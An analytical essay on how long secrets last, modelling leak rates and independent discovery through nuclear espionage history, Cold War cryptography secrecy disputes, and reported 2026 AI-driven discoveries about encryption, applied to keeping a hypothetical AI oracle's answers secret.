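In its report's summary, the Defense Science Board task force (1970) considered it unlikely that classified information would stay secure for as long as five years. It thought it more reasonable to assume that others would learn the information in as little as one year, through independent discovery, spying or other means. Later in the report, the task force answered the Pentagon's question about how long secrets can be expected to last. It guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, but said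 nobody should rely on keeping vital information secret for more than one year.

Five years is therefore an average in one place and close to an upper limit in another. If secrets leak at a constant rate and last five years on average, about 37% of them survive for longer than five years and 82% for longer than one, whereas few would outlast five years if that were close to the limit. The one-year figure in the answer is a planning assumption rather than an estimate of a typical lifetime, because planners should prepare for an early leak even if most secrets last longer.

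The report gives no data for either figure. The members relied on their experience and on conversations with officials and scientists, and they admitted that they had too little time and staff to explore the whole subject. They were also considering military science and technology in general, not just nuclear weapons. Some of them would have preferred complete openness, which may have biased them towards short estimates. But several had spent years doing secret work, so their guess was at least informed.

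The task force thought the Pentagon could benefit from cutting the amount of classified technical information by perhaps 90%. It wanted to leave most research open, concentrate secrecy on detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques, and give each secret an expiry date, usually after one to five years. It believed secrecy was sometimes better at keeping information from America's friends than from its enemies. It noted that the American lead in microwave electronics and computers had grown after the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime research.

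The task force warned that secrecy gives only a temporary lead unless each advance is followed by another. An oracle could supply those advances, so a government that only wanted to stay ahead of a rival might tolerate steady leaks of old answers, except any that are dangerous in anybody's hands.

### A simple model of leaks

The earlier comparison of Groves's compartments was based on the assumption that each person had a one in a thousand chance of betraying a secret in a year. The same kind of assumption gives an estimate of how long a secret will last.

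Suppose *N* people have access to a secret, and each leaks it independently at a rate *p* a year. In a very short time *dt*, the chance that a particular person leaks it is *p dt*, so the chance that somebody does is about *pN dt*. Let *S*(*t*) be the chance that the secret has survived for *t* years. This chance falls at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = −*pNS*

and since the secret is certainly intact at the start, the solution is

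*S*(*t*) = exp(−*pNt*).

The median lifetime, the time at which *S* reaches one half, is ln 2/(*pN*), or about 0.69/(*pN*), so doubling the number of people halves it.

Dividing the four known spies at Los Alamos by the number of people with access and the number of years they had it gives an estimate of *p*. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, reads the project's employment graph as showing at most a couple of thousand contractor staff there. Two thousand people over about two years make 4,000 person-years, so *p* is 4/4,000, or 0.001. With so few spies, chance alone makes the figure uncertain. The usual 95% range for a count of four is about one to ten, which would put *p* between 0.0003 and 0.0026.

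The choice of *N* makes even more difference. *Manhattan District History* (Truslow, 1973) puts the town's population at 5,675 by the end of 1944 and about 8,200 in 1945. These totals include children, construction workers, and soldiers such as the original detachment's enlisted men, who were not allowed to know what the work was. Using the 1944 figure for both years lowers *p* to about 0.00035. The whole Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak, and even ten spies among them over two years would give a rate of only 0.00004. But most of those people had no access to the bomb's design, so the smallest group is the best choice, though even some of its members knew only a little.

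### Grimes's estimate

The physicist David Robert Grimes used a similar model to test conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the moon landings. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), he took three real scandals that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. He then calculated the lowest leak rate per person consistent with that assumption.

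- The National Security Agency's PRISM programme of internet surveillance lasted about six years before Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013. With 30,000 people involved, the rate is 4.09 in a million per person per year.
- The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, lasted 25 years after penicillin became available. With 6,700 people involved, the rate is 4.20 in a million.
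- The FBI's laboratory knew for six years about serious faults in its forensic work before they became public. With 500 people involved, the rate is 245 in a million.

The table shows the median lifetimes at the lowest and highest of these rates and at the Los Alamos rate. The last row is for an answer that a public oracle has given to a million customers.

| People with access | *p* = 0.001 (Los Alamos) | *p* = 0.000245 (FBI laboratory) | *p* = 0.000004 (PRISM) |
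|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 years | 283 years | 17,300 years |
| 100 | 7 years | 28 years | 1,730 years |
| 1,000 | 8 months | 2.8 years | 173 years |
| 1,000,000 | 6 hours | 1 day | 2 months |

A thousand people would keep a secret for about eight months at one leak rate and 173 years at another. The last row is the only one where the practical advice is much the same whichever rate is right.

Five weeks later, Grimes corrected his formula, which was wrong when the number of people who know a secret changes over time. It implied that the chance that the secret had already come out could fall as those people died. In the new formula (Grimes 2016, *Correction*), that chance never falls. His three estimates of *p* still stand because they assume a constant number of people.

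### Why the estimates differ

Most of the gap comes from how each calculation counts people. Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff, although he thought far fewer knew about PRISM, because he wanted a minimum for *p*. If only 1,000 people knew, the same calculation gives about 0.00012, thirty times his figure and about an eighth of the Los Alamos rate.

The two calculations also count different events. Grimes's counts exposure to the public, whereas the Los Alamos spies told one foreign government and tried to keep anyone else from finding out. By his measure, Seborer's spying was itself a secret that lasted more than seventy years. People who want to keep an oracle's answer from a hostile government need the rate of private leaks, which is probably higher because a spy can pass on a secret and keep his job.

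Circumstances probably explain some of the difference too. Los Alamos recruited in a hurry, when the Soviet Union was an American ally and many educated people admired it. The NSA had more time to vet its staff. A single value of *p* for all organisations is therefore unrealistic, as Grimes acknowledges.

All these estimates come from secrets that leaked, which pushes *p* up. Grimes admits that this may bias his figures but thinks his generous head counts more than offset it. The Los Alamos estimate has no such allowance. A weapons laboratory chosen at random, including from those with no known spies, would probably give a lower rate.

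### When leaks are not independent

The model assumes that each person is equally likely to turn traitor in any year. Fuchs, however, was already a spy when he arrived at Los Alamos. More vetting might have stopped him, but a shorter stay would not have made him loyal. If one recruit in 500 is a spy from the start, a group of 1,000 has about a 14% chance of containing none. A group without spies might keep its secret for decades, while the others lose theirs almost at once. The yearly risk of a leak then falls over time, because a group that has kept a secret for ten years probably has no spies.

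People also influence one another, so leaks come in clusters. Julius Rosenberg recruited his brother-in-law, Greenglass, and Seborer came from a family with several links to Soviet intelligence. Such connections sometimes make leaks easier to detect. Gold collected material from both Fuchs and Greenglass, so when Fuchs confessed in 1950, the trail led through Gold to Greenglass and then to Rosenberg.

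Theft of stored files is a more serious problem for the model, because the thief need not be one of the *N* people. In January 2018, Israeli agents broke into the Tehran warehouse and took tens of thousands of pages and about 180 compact discs in one night. Letting fewer Iranians read the files would not have prevented the theft.

Computers also let one insider take far more. In the 1990s Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, copied weapon-design programs and data onto portable tapes. The FBI estimated that they held the equivalent of about 400,000 pages, some forty times what all the Soviet spies took from the Manhattan Project. No evidence emerged that Lee gave the tapes to anyone, but investigators never recovered several of them. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secrets, the government dropped the other 58, and the judge apologised for the conditions of his detention.

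In November 2026 the US Air Force was investigating a breach of Cloud One, which hosts most of its computer systems, including some that hold missile-defence data. Oliveira (2026), in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship cloud computing platform*, reports that the intruders reached the controls of the whole platform and could have accessed vast amounts of information. It is not clear whether they took any.

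The model can include such thefts through a second rate, *h*, the chance per year that an intruder copies the store. The chance that a secret survives for *t* years is then exp(−(*pN* + *h*)*t*), and the median lifetime is ln 2/(*pN* + *h*). Suppose 20 people may read one of an oracle's answers and *p* is 0.001. Without intruders, the median lifetime is about 35 years, and cutting the readers to five raises it to about 139. If an intruder also has a 5% chance each year of copying the store, the same cut raises the median only from about 10 years to about 13.

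Storing answers together also changes how losses are spread over time. If an oracle's owner keeps 1,000 answers in separate places, each with a 1% chance of theft in a year, the owner can expect to lose about ten every year. If all 1,000 are on one system with the same 1% chance, the owner will probably lose nothing for decades and then lose them all at once. The long quiet period might look like evidence that the system is secure. A thief who copied the oracle's weights could also ask it new questions and get answers its owner had never seen.

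## Could outsiders work the secrets out, and did secrecy delay them?

A country doesn't need to steal a secret if its own scientists can work it out without a leak, which is called independent discovery. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory ran an experiment to see whether outsiders could design a fission bomb this way.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1960 France became the fourth country to test a nuclear bomb, and American analysts began to worry about an "Nth country", meaning any that might follow. In spring 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a "credible" nuclear weapon from public sources. Both had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published the surviving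 records, but government reviewers removed nearly all the physics from them.

Under the rules described in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), laboratory staff would run calculations and experiments for the physicists, using only methods in the open literature, and would answer only the exact question asked. James Frank, the weapon designer who edited the reports, compared the staff to a New Englander who tells a tourist that yes, the road goes to Boston, without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way. All communication was in writing, so that nobody could give a hint by raising an eyebrow. The physicists were forbidden to read anything secret, but they needed Q clearances because whatever they designed would be Restricted Data.

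The laboratory expected the work to take a year. The physicists submitted their final design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, almost half of it spent on documentation. In April 1967 the laboratory gave them the results of a hypothetical test, and a cake with the words "Welcome to the Club". Later that year, the State Department called the design workable in a notice. Dobson recalled Frank saying that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

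Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubted that the design was a success. Two reviewers wrote, in the uncensored parts of the laboratory's critique, that their own calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures and that confidence in the bomb's expected power seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein guessed that it would have produced a few kilotons at most, against about 15 at Hiroshima. Records released since then strengthen the case for success a little, because Frank said in his briefings that the design had succeeded, and presented this as an unclassified fact. But the calculated power is still secret, and the laboratory was judging its own experiment.

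The physicists were also unusually able. Frank put them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. They could use a weapons laboratory's computers and library, and they noted some "possible security leaks" there and in the open literature. Unlike the scientists of 1943, they knew a bomb could work.

The experiment shows that a small, capable team could get at least close to a working fission design by 1967. It did not test how fast such a team could build the bomb, since the laboratory excluded engineering, manufacture and the production of nuclear material. The physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without test explosions.

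### The student at Princeton

John Aristotle Phillips had much less help. He was a Princeton undergraduate who considered himself a below-average physics student, and in 1976 he wrote a paper on the design of a crude plutonium bomb. He wanted to show that the design was no longer much of a secret and that governments should therefore guard plutonium better. His adviser, the physicist Freeman Dyson, refused to tell him anything classified. Phillips used declassified reports and books, and phoned companies under false pretences.

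Lange recalls in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column in Princeton's alumni magazine, that Phillips got an A and refused Pakistani officials' request for a copy of the paper. Dyson took it out of circulation. He later wrote that the sketch of the bomb was too rough for anyone to say whether it would explode, but that he was frightened by how quickly a 20-year-old had collected the information. The paper is therefore weaker evidence than the Livermore experiment that outsiders could design a bomb, but better evidence that they could find the relevant sources, as Morland did for the hydrogen bomb three years later.

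### Five hydrogen bombs

The hydrogen bomb was a harder problem, and five countries solved it. The table gives each country's first test of a full thermonuclear design, leaving out earlier partial designs such as a Soviet bomb tested in 1953.

| Country | First fission test | First full thermonuclear test | Years between | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 | British and refugee scientists in the wartime project |
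| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 | Early American ideas from Fuchs, which did not work |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 | Debris from a Soviet test, supplied by the United States |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 | Soviet help with nuclear technology until 1960, but none clearly established with the hydrogen bomb |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 | A hint from a British scientist in 1967 |

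Testing a bomb in the open air released debris that other countries could analyse. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) concludes that British scientists learned the key to the hydrogen bomb by analysing debris from the Soviet test of 1955. Other historians give the British physicists more of the credit. Oppenheimer and the science administrator Vannevar Bush had urged the government to delay the first American hydrogen bomb test, partly because they expected Soviet scientists to learn a lot from the fallout.

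French participants recalled that William Cook, who had helped to lead the British programme, confirmed through a French attaché in London which of their ideas was right. The French already had the idea but had not recognised its importance. This supports Bethe's view that capable physicists can overlook the answer, although China, with a much poorer economy, found it in a third of the time. Secrecy may have delayed France by some years, but it did not stop any of the four countries that followed the United States.

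### How much time did spying save the Soviet Union?

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian David Holloway's estimate that the Soviet Union could have built a fission bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. The Soviets tested a copy of the American design in August 1949, so on his estimate spying saved them two or three years. The historian Michael Gordin thinks it may have saved no time, because Soviet scientists put so much work into checking what the spies sent, though he accepts that it spared them a good deal of uncertainty. The paper favors Holloway's estimate because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but treats it as an informed guess.

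The dates suggest that the bomb's design was not the main obstacle. Soviet intelligence had the design in June 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until more than four years later. It spent most of that time finding uranium and building the industry to turn it into plutonium. In 1945 Soviet teams took about 100 tons of uranium compounds from Germany, which the project's physicists thought saved them about a year. Prisoners built much of the plant, and the first reactor for making plutonium in quantity did not start until June 1948.

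Suppose one team designs a bomb while another produces the material for it. The bomb is ready when the slower team finishes. If the material takes four years, stealing a design that would have taken six years saves two, and stealing one that would have taken three saves none. Soviet physicists were good enough that designing a bomb themselves may not have taken much longer than producing the material.

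Spies could also shorten *M*, since they passed on information about plants and reactors as well as the bomb. The American government shortened it too, by publishing the Smyth Report. Gordin describes how Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems in separating isotopes and as a textbook for thousands of newly drafted engineers. Groves had approved it because he thought the valuable secrets were the most technical ones. Gordin thinks Groves's critics, who worried more about the general outline, were closer to the truth.

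Even a short delay to the Soviet bomb might have mattered. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that Stalin agreed to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he expected the bomb to deter the United States. He had other reasons, including the Communist victory in China, so nobody can say whether a later bomb would have prevented the war.

### The break with Britain

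The 1946 Act stopped the American government from sharing Restricted Data with any foreign country, including Britain, its wartime partner on the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1943 to combine their countries' work on the bomb and in 1944 to continue cooperating after the war. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Most members of Congress knew nothing of these agreements when they passed the Act.

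In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb anyway. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and he and his colleagues could reconstruct much of the American work from memory. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, almost six years after the decision. Like the Soviet Union, it spent much of that time building production plants, and its first reactor for making plutonium in quantity did not start until 1950.

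The break was expensive for Britain and probably slowed it down, but it did little for American security. Fuchs, a member of the British mission, had already given the design to the Soviet Union. Britain also became an independent source of the same knowledge, with its own laboratories and staff who might leak. The two governments resumed full cooperation in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. If an oracle's owner refused to share answers with an ally, that might likewise give the ally a reason to build its own.

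### Material that inspectors can count

As part of the Livermore experiment, a laboratory employee estimated what an imaginary small country would need to make plutonium. The plant would cost about $60 million, and running it would take several hundred people, 100 tons of uranium and about $10 million a year. Three physicists had produced the bomb design, doing some of the work part-time.

Uranium and plutonium are easier to control than knowledge because they are physical. Stolen plutonium is missing from the store, but somebody can copy a design and its owner might never notice. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check a country's records against their own measurements, then use seals and cameras to monitor the material they have counted. A country that wants to make its own material needs mines, large plants and special equipment, which satellite images and customs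 checks may reveal.

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In 2026 there are nine. Secrecy about bomb design can't explain much of the difference if three young physicists could get close to a design in the 1960s and Libya had a design but no bomb. Control of nuclear material explains more, along with alliances, treaties and the decision of many capable countries not to try to build a bomb. The National Security Archive also considers access to material the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, although it agrees that design information deserves special protection.

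But material controls depend partly on secrecy. Khan's stolen centrifuge designs gave Pakistan a way to enrich uranium without oversight by inspectors. Secrecy about how to make the material probably delayed more countries than secrecy about the bomb itself. Some knowledge is also hard to pass on through spying or published papers. Frank told his audiences that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints, because designers and engineers learn a great deal by practice and from one another.

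### Adding independent discovery to the leak model

In the earlier model, *N* people know a secret and each leaks it at a rate *p* a year. Let *r* be the chance per year that an outsider discovers the same thing. The chance that the secret survives for *t* years is then

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*pN* + *r*)*t*)

and the median lifetime is ln 2/(*pN* + *r*). The rate of theft from storage, *h*, would go into the same sum.

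Vetting lowers *p*, and need-to-know lowers *N*. Neither changes *r*, which depends on how many outsiders are looking, how skilled they are and what they already know. Even if nobody could read the secret, its median lifetime would be no longer than ln 2/*r*.

The hydrogen bomb gives a rough value for *r*. The Soviet Union, Britain, China and France took a combined 22.5 years to get from their first fission tests to their first full thermonuclear ones. Four successes in 22.5 years is a rate of about 0.18 per country per year. This estimate could be too low, because those years include engineering and testing after the discovery. It could also be too high, because some of the countries had help and the calculation leaves out countries that built fission bombs and stopped there.

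| People who know the secret (*p* = 0.001) | Median lifetime if nobody else is looking | One rival country (*r* = 0.18) | Three rival countries (*r* = 0.54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 years | 2.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 10 | 69 years | 3.6 years | 1.3 years |
| None | No limit | 3.9 years | 1.3 years |

Cutting the number of readers from 100 to 10 adds 62 years to the median if nobody else is looking, but about two months if three rivals are looking.

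A government can influence *r* in other ways. It can withhold related research, as American scientists did with their measurements on graphite in 1940, or deny outsiders the materials they need for experiments. It can also try to hide the fact that an answer exists, so as not to encourage rivals. Clearances help hide that fact only by preventing leaks, and they can't stop a rival who is already looking for the answer.

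### Which of an oracle's answers would need only a reader?

The nuclear record suggests sorting dangerous answers by what else a person needs in order to use them.

| Answer | What else the user needs | What a government could control besides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon design | Enriched uranium or plutonium, and a factory | The material and the equipment to make it |
| A recipe for a dangerous chemical or germ | Ingredients, laboratory equipment and practical skill | Some suppliers and some ingredients |
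| A flaw in widely used software | A computer | Very little, except by repairing the software |
| A way to break a common form of encryption | A computer, perhaps a large one | Large computers in some cases, and how soon people replace the encryption |

An oracle could weaken the barriers in the first two rows by suggesting a cheaper way to make the material or a substitute for a controlled ingredient, and by coaching a user through the practical steps that blueprints leave out. So a government that relied on material controls would still need to restrict answers about how to get around them.

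For software, even using an answer defensively can reveal it. Attackers can learn where a flaw is from its repair, much as foreign scientists learned about a bomb from its fallout. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of research on AI systems that anyone can download, includes an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, turned published security repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the repairs. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

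### How soon could another model find the same answer?

A rival's AI could discover an oracle's answer without a leak. One way to estimate how soon that could happen is to measure how far the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones, which people can use only through a company's service.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) identified the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each major downloadable model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

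Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its own index since January 2026. Its October figure for hacking skills was six to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the hacking gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, but four to six on public tests. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, so the longer figure may be closer to the real difference in ability.

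If rivals find an answer after three months on average, *r* is about 4 per year. With 1,000 readers and *p* at 0.001, the median lifetime is then about 51 days. Cutting the readers to ten raises it to 63 days. Without independent discovery, the same cut would raise it from eight months to 69 years.

The assumption of a constant *r* is less realistic for AI than for countries. A model may have almost no chance of finding an answer that a slightly better one would find as soon as somebody asked. The secret would then last until the better model came out and somebody asked it the question. If that model were downloadable and had many users, somebody could ask soon after its release, and its developer would not be able to make it refuse. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the downloadable GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or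 potentially dangerous biology tasks that evaluators set it.

The measured gaps could also be misleading in either direction. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so downloadable models might take longer than three months to match an answer from an unreleased oracle. An oracle that helped its owner improve AI might widen the gap further. But a hostile government could have a private model that was better than anything downloadable. Two models with similar average scores also can't necessarily solve the same hard problem.

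Anthropic and OpenAI have already had to decide what to do with dangerous answers of this kind. On 2 December 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use, but said there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic 2026). They didn't say whether they had found the same ones. Both companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

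They are relying on secrecy only for a short time. They told the government promptly and are moving their own systems to newer encryption, which rests on different mathematics, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. The statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If downloadable models become as capable as those unreleased ones before other organisations have replaced their encryption, restricting access at the two companies will no longer protect those organisations.

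## What happened when governments tried to keep mathematics secret?

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 are mathematical, and American law has no category like Restricted Data for mathematics. So officials who wanted to keep encryption discoveries secret have had to rely on patent law, export rules and persuasion. They tried all three in the late 1970s, when university researchers began publishing the kind of work only government codebreakers had done before.

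### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop an inventor from publishing his invention. Patent Office staff consider whether publishing a patent application might harm national security, and they show any that might to the defence agencies. If an agency concludes that it would, the office must issue a secrecy order. The inventor then gets no patent and may not describe the invention to anyone who doesn't already know about it. If he wilfully breaks the order, he can go to prison for two years, pay a fine of $10,000 and lose his right to a patent.

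In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it any number of times. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce, and he can ask the agency to compensate him for any damage the order causes and any use the government makes of the invention. If they can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay him up to 75% of what it considers fair, and he can sue for the rest. He has to prove what he lost, which is difficult when he was never free to offer the invention to customers.

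The Patent Office counted a little over 6,000 secrecy orders in force in the early 2020s. Officials impose roughly a hundred new ones in a typical year and lift fewer. Many cover work that the government paid for, but some, known as "John Doe" orders, cover work funded only with private money.

The Act is much narrower than the born-secret rule. It applies only when an inventor has applied for a patent and an official has examined the invention and decided it should be secret. Someone who prints the same idea in a journal without applying for a patent hasn't broken the Act. A purely mathematical result can't be patented, so the Act would not have covered the 2026 findings unless the companies had tried to patent a practical use of them.

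### The cryptography dispute of 1976 to 1982

Cryptography is the study of how to encrypt messages and how to break that encryption. Until the 1970s nearly all serious American work on it took place inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a paper on public-key cryptography. In older systems, two people had to agree on a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages. With public-key cryptography, anyone could encrypt a message using the recipient's published key, but only the recipient could decrypt it, using a second, private key. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a practical way to do this, now known as RSA.

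That July Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, wrote to the institute, which was about to hold a conference with several papers on cryptography. He pointed out that the arms export regulations covered cryptography, so authors whose work might reach foreigners could need a government licence. He didn't mention that he worked for the NSA. The agency denied that it had prompted the letter, and a Senate committee later accepted the denial.

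Meyer had no power to enforce anything, but university lawyers took him seriously. The RSA researchers had offered their paper to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and they held back thousands of copies for months while lawyers considered the risk. At the conference in October, Hellman presented papers by two of his students because Stanford was more willing to defend a professor in court than a student. The students stood next to him. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that using the export rules against such publications would be unconstitutional, but the advice stayed private for about two years.

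The government also used the Invention Secrecy Act. In April 1978 the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, issued secrecy orders to two sets of inventors. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed an encryption device. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had used their own money to design a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Davida and Nicolai both told the press about the orders. Davida's university protested, and the government withdrew his order in June and Nicolai's in October. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, blamed Davida's order on a bureaucratic mistake.

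These were odd inventions to choose, because RSA was far more important. When its inventors applied for a patent in December 1977, which they eventually received, they had already published the method, so a secrecy order would have achieved nothing. The Act works best against inventors who go to the Patent Office before they tell anyone else, and they don't necessarily have the most dangerous ideas.

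In October 1978 Inman, the NSA's director, suggested in an interview with *Science* that the agency might be given authority over cryptography like the Energy Department's over nuclear information. In January 1979 he argued in a public speech that unrestricted publication could harm the agency's ability both to read foreign messages and to protect American ones. At his request, the American Council on Education set up a study group of academics and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group considered and rejected a law that would make authors submit certain papers before publication. In February 1981 it recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send papers on cryptography to the NSA. The agency could ask for changes or delay, and the authors could refuse. Davida, who was in the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review was unnecessary and harmful.

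Some researchers sent in their papers, and the agency objected to very few. In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told a scientific meeting that other fields, such as computing and lasers, should adopt similar reviews. He warned that a "tidal wave" of public anger would otherwise lead to harsher laws. That September, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the country would gain more security from scientific achievement than from secrecy, but it was willing to keep cryptography's voluntary arrangement. The arrangement fell out of use as the field grew.

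Officials would have had trouble with foreign researchers even under Inman's proposals. In January 1987 the Patent Office, this time at the Army's request, put a secrecy order on a method of proving one's identity by computer. Shamir and two colleagues in Israel had invented the method and had already lectured on it in several countries. The government withdrew the order within weeks.

### Two secrets that outsiders found again

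While American officials were trying to restrict public-key cryptography, their British counterparts already had it. James Ellis, of the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, had shown in a secret report in January 1970 that such a system was possible in principle. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical version, essentially the same as RSA. GCHQ made this work public only in December 1997, about a month after Ellis died.

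The other case concerns differential cryptanalysis, a general method of testing how strong a cipher is. A team at IBM discovered it in 1974 while designing what became the Data Encryption Standard, the American government's cipher for civilian use. The NSA already knew the method and asked IBM not to reveal it. Eli Biham and Shamir published it in 1990, and in 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, confirmed that the team had known about it since 1974.

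| Discovery | Found in secret | Found by outsiders | Secrecy lifetime | Officially admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | 1975, published in November 1976 | Five to seven years | 1997 |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | About three and a half years | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | About 1990 | At least 16 years | 1994 |

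As far as anyone knows, no spy or leaker gave away any of these secrets. Outsiders worked them out themselves, as Livermore's two young physicists had done with much of a bomb design. The fact that the agencies had made these discoveries first stayed secret for much longer. But historians know about them only because outsiders repeated the work, and GCHQ and the NSA may have made others that no outsider has repeated.

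Progress in the British case also depended on who heard the problem. GCHQ's mathematicians failed for more than three years to turn Ellis's idea into a working system. Cocks had been at the agency for only a few weeks when somebody described the problem to him, and he solved it in an evening. After Diffie and Hellman published the same problem, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman took about five months to solve it. A secret agency can find the right person only among its own staff. GCHQ got little benefit from its lead because computers were then too slow and expensive for it to use the method widely. Britain got none of the industry that grew up around the method.

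Differential cryptanalysis is a better precedent for officials. IBM used it to strengthen the new encryption standard before anybody depended on it, and Biham and Shamir later found that the standard resisted the method unusually well. Users benefited from a secret discovery without knowing about it. But neither IBM nor the NSA would explain some of the design choices, so critics wondered for years whether the agency had hidden a weakness in them. Other designers didn't know the method and kept producing ciphers that it could break.

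### The encryption findings of 2026

Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI made discoveries that are the closest thing so far to an oracle's dangerous answers, because they were true, new and useful to an attacker with little more than a computer. The US government has adopted "Super Intelligence" as its term for AI, but applies it to American companies' existing models. The NSA and two other agencies used the term in a joint statement in December.

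*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a government AI-testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics relevant to encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

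Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to a story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One said Anthropic's research had been paused since October, and both said Google's practically stopped in November. VandeHei is less sure that every company complied.

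*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises other publications' accounts of the pause at OpenAI. The technology publication *The Information* reported that in mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The *New York Times* reported that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Such a team would be a compartment much like those in the nuclear programme, but inside a private company.

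Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to publish separate research on the mathematics behind two of the new encryption standards. These "post-quantum" standards are designed to withstand future quantum computers, and governments want everyone to move to them. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) gives the order of events. Anthropic showed the work privately to several cryptographers in November. On 26 November, *Nature* ran a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. Then somebody posted a cryptic message pointing to the website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement. Rumours spread that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. Anthropic published the research on 30 November, and the group found no practical danger to any standard in use.

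Knodel notes the irony that people took the existence of a group meant for calm assessment as evidence of a catastrophe. The rumours were wrong about that research but right that something else was going on. *The Information* reported the pause at OpenAI on the same day Anthropic published.

Two days later, on 2 December, the government announced that companies had made discoveries affecting encryption in use. VandeHei reports that even the companies hadn't expected the warning so soon. In a separate release, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. In its guidance, the NSA told them to find and remove several older methods but, as Matishak and Martin observe, didn't say that anyone had weakened them. Some reporters connected the warning to the wrong research, which for a few days unintentionally drew attention away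 from the actual discoveries. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), for example, presented the warning as a response to Anthropic's published papers.

The secrecy didn't last. On 3 December the *Financial Times* reported that unpublished work by OpenAI and Anthropic lay behind the warning. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, told the newspaper that the discovery concerned other algorithms. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse: "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that officials had briefed him too. He advised people to assume that two widely used families of encryption were affected, in a post that *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*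 (Tsai, 2026) reproduces.

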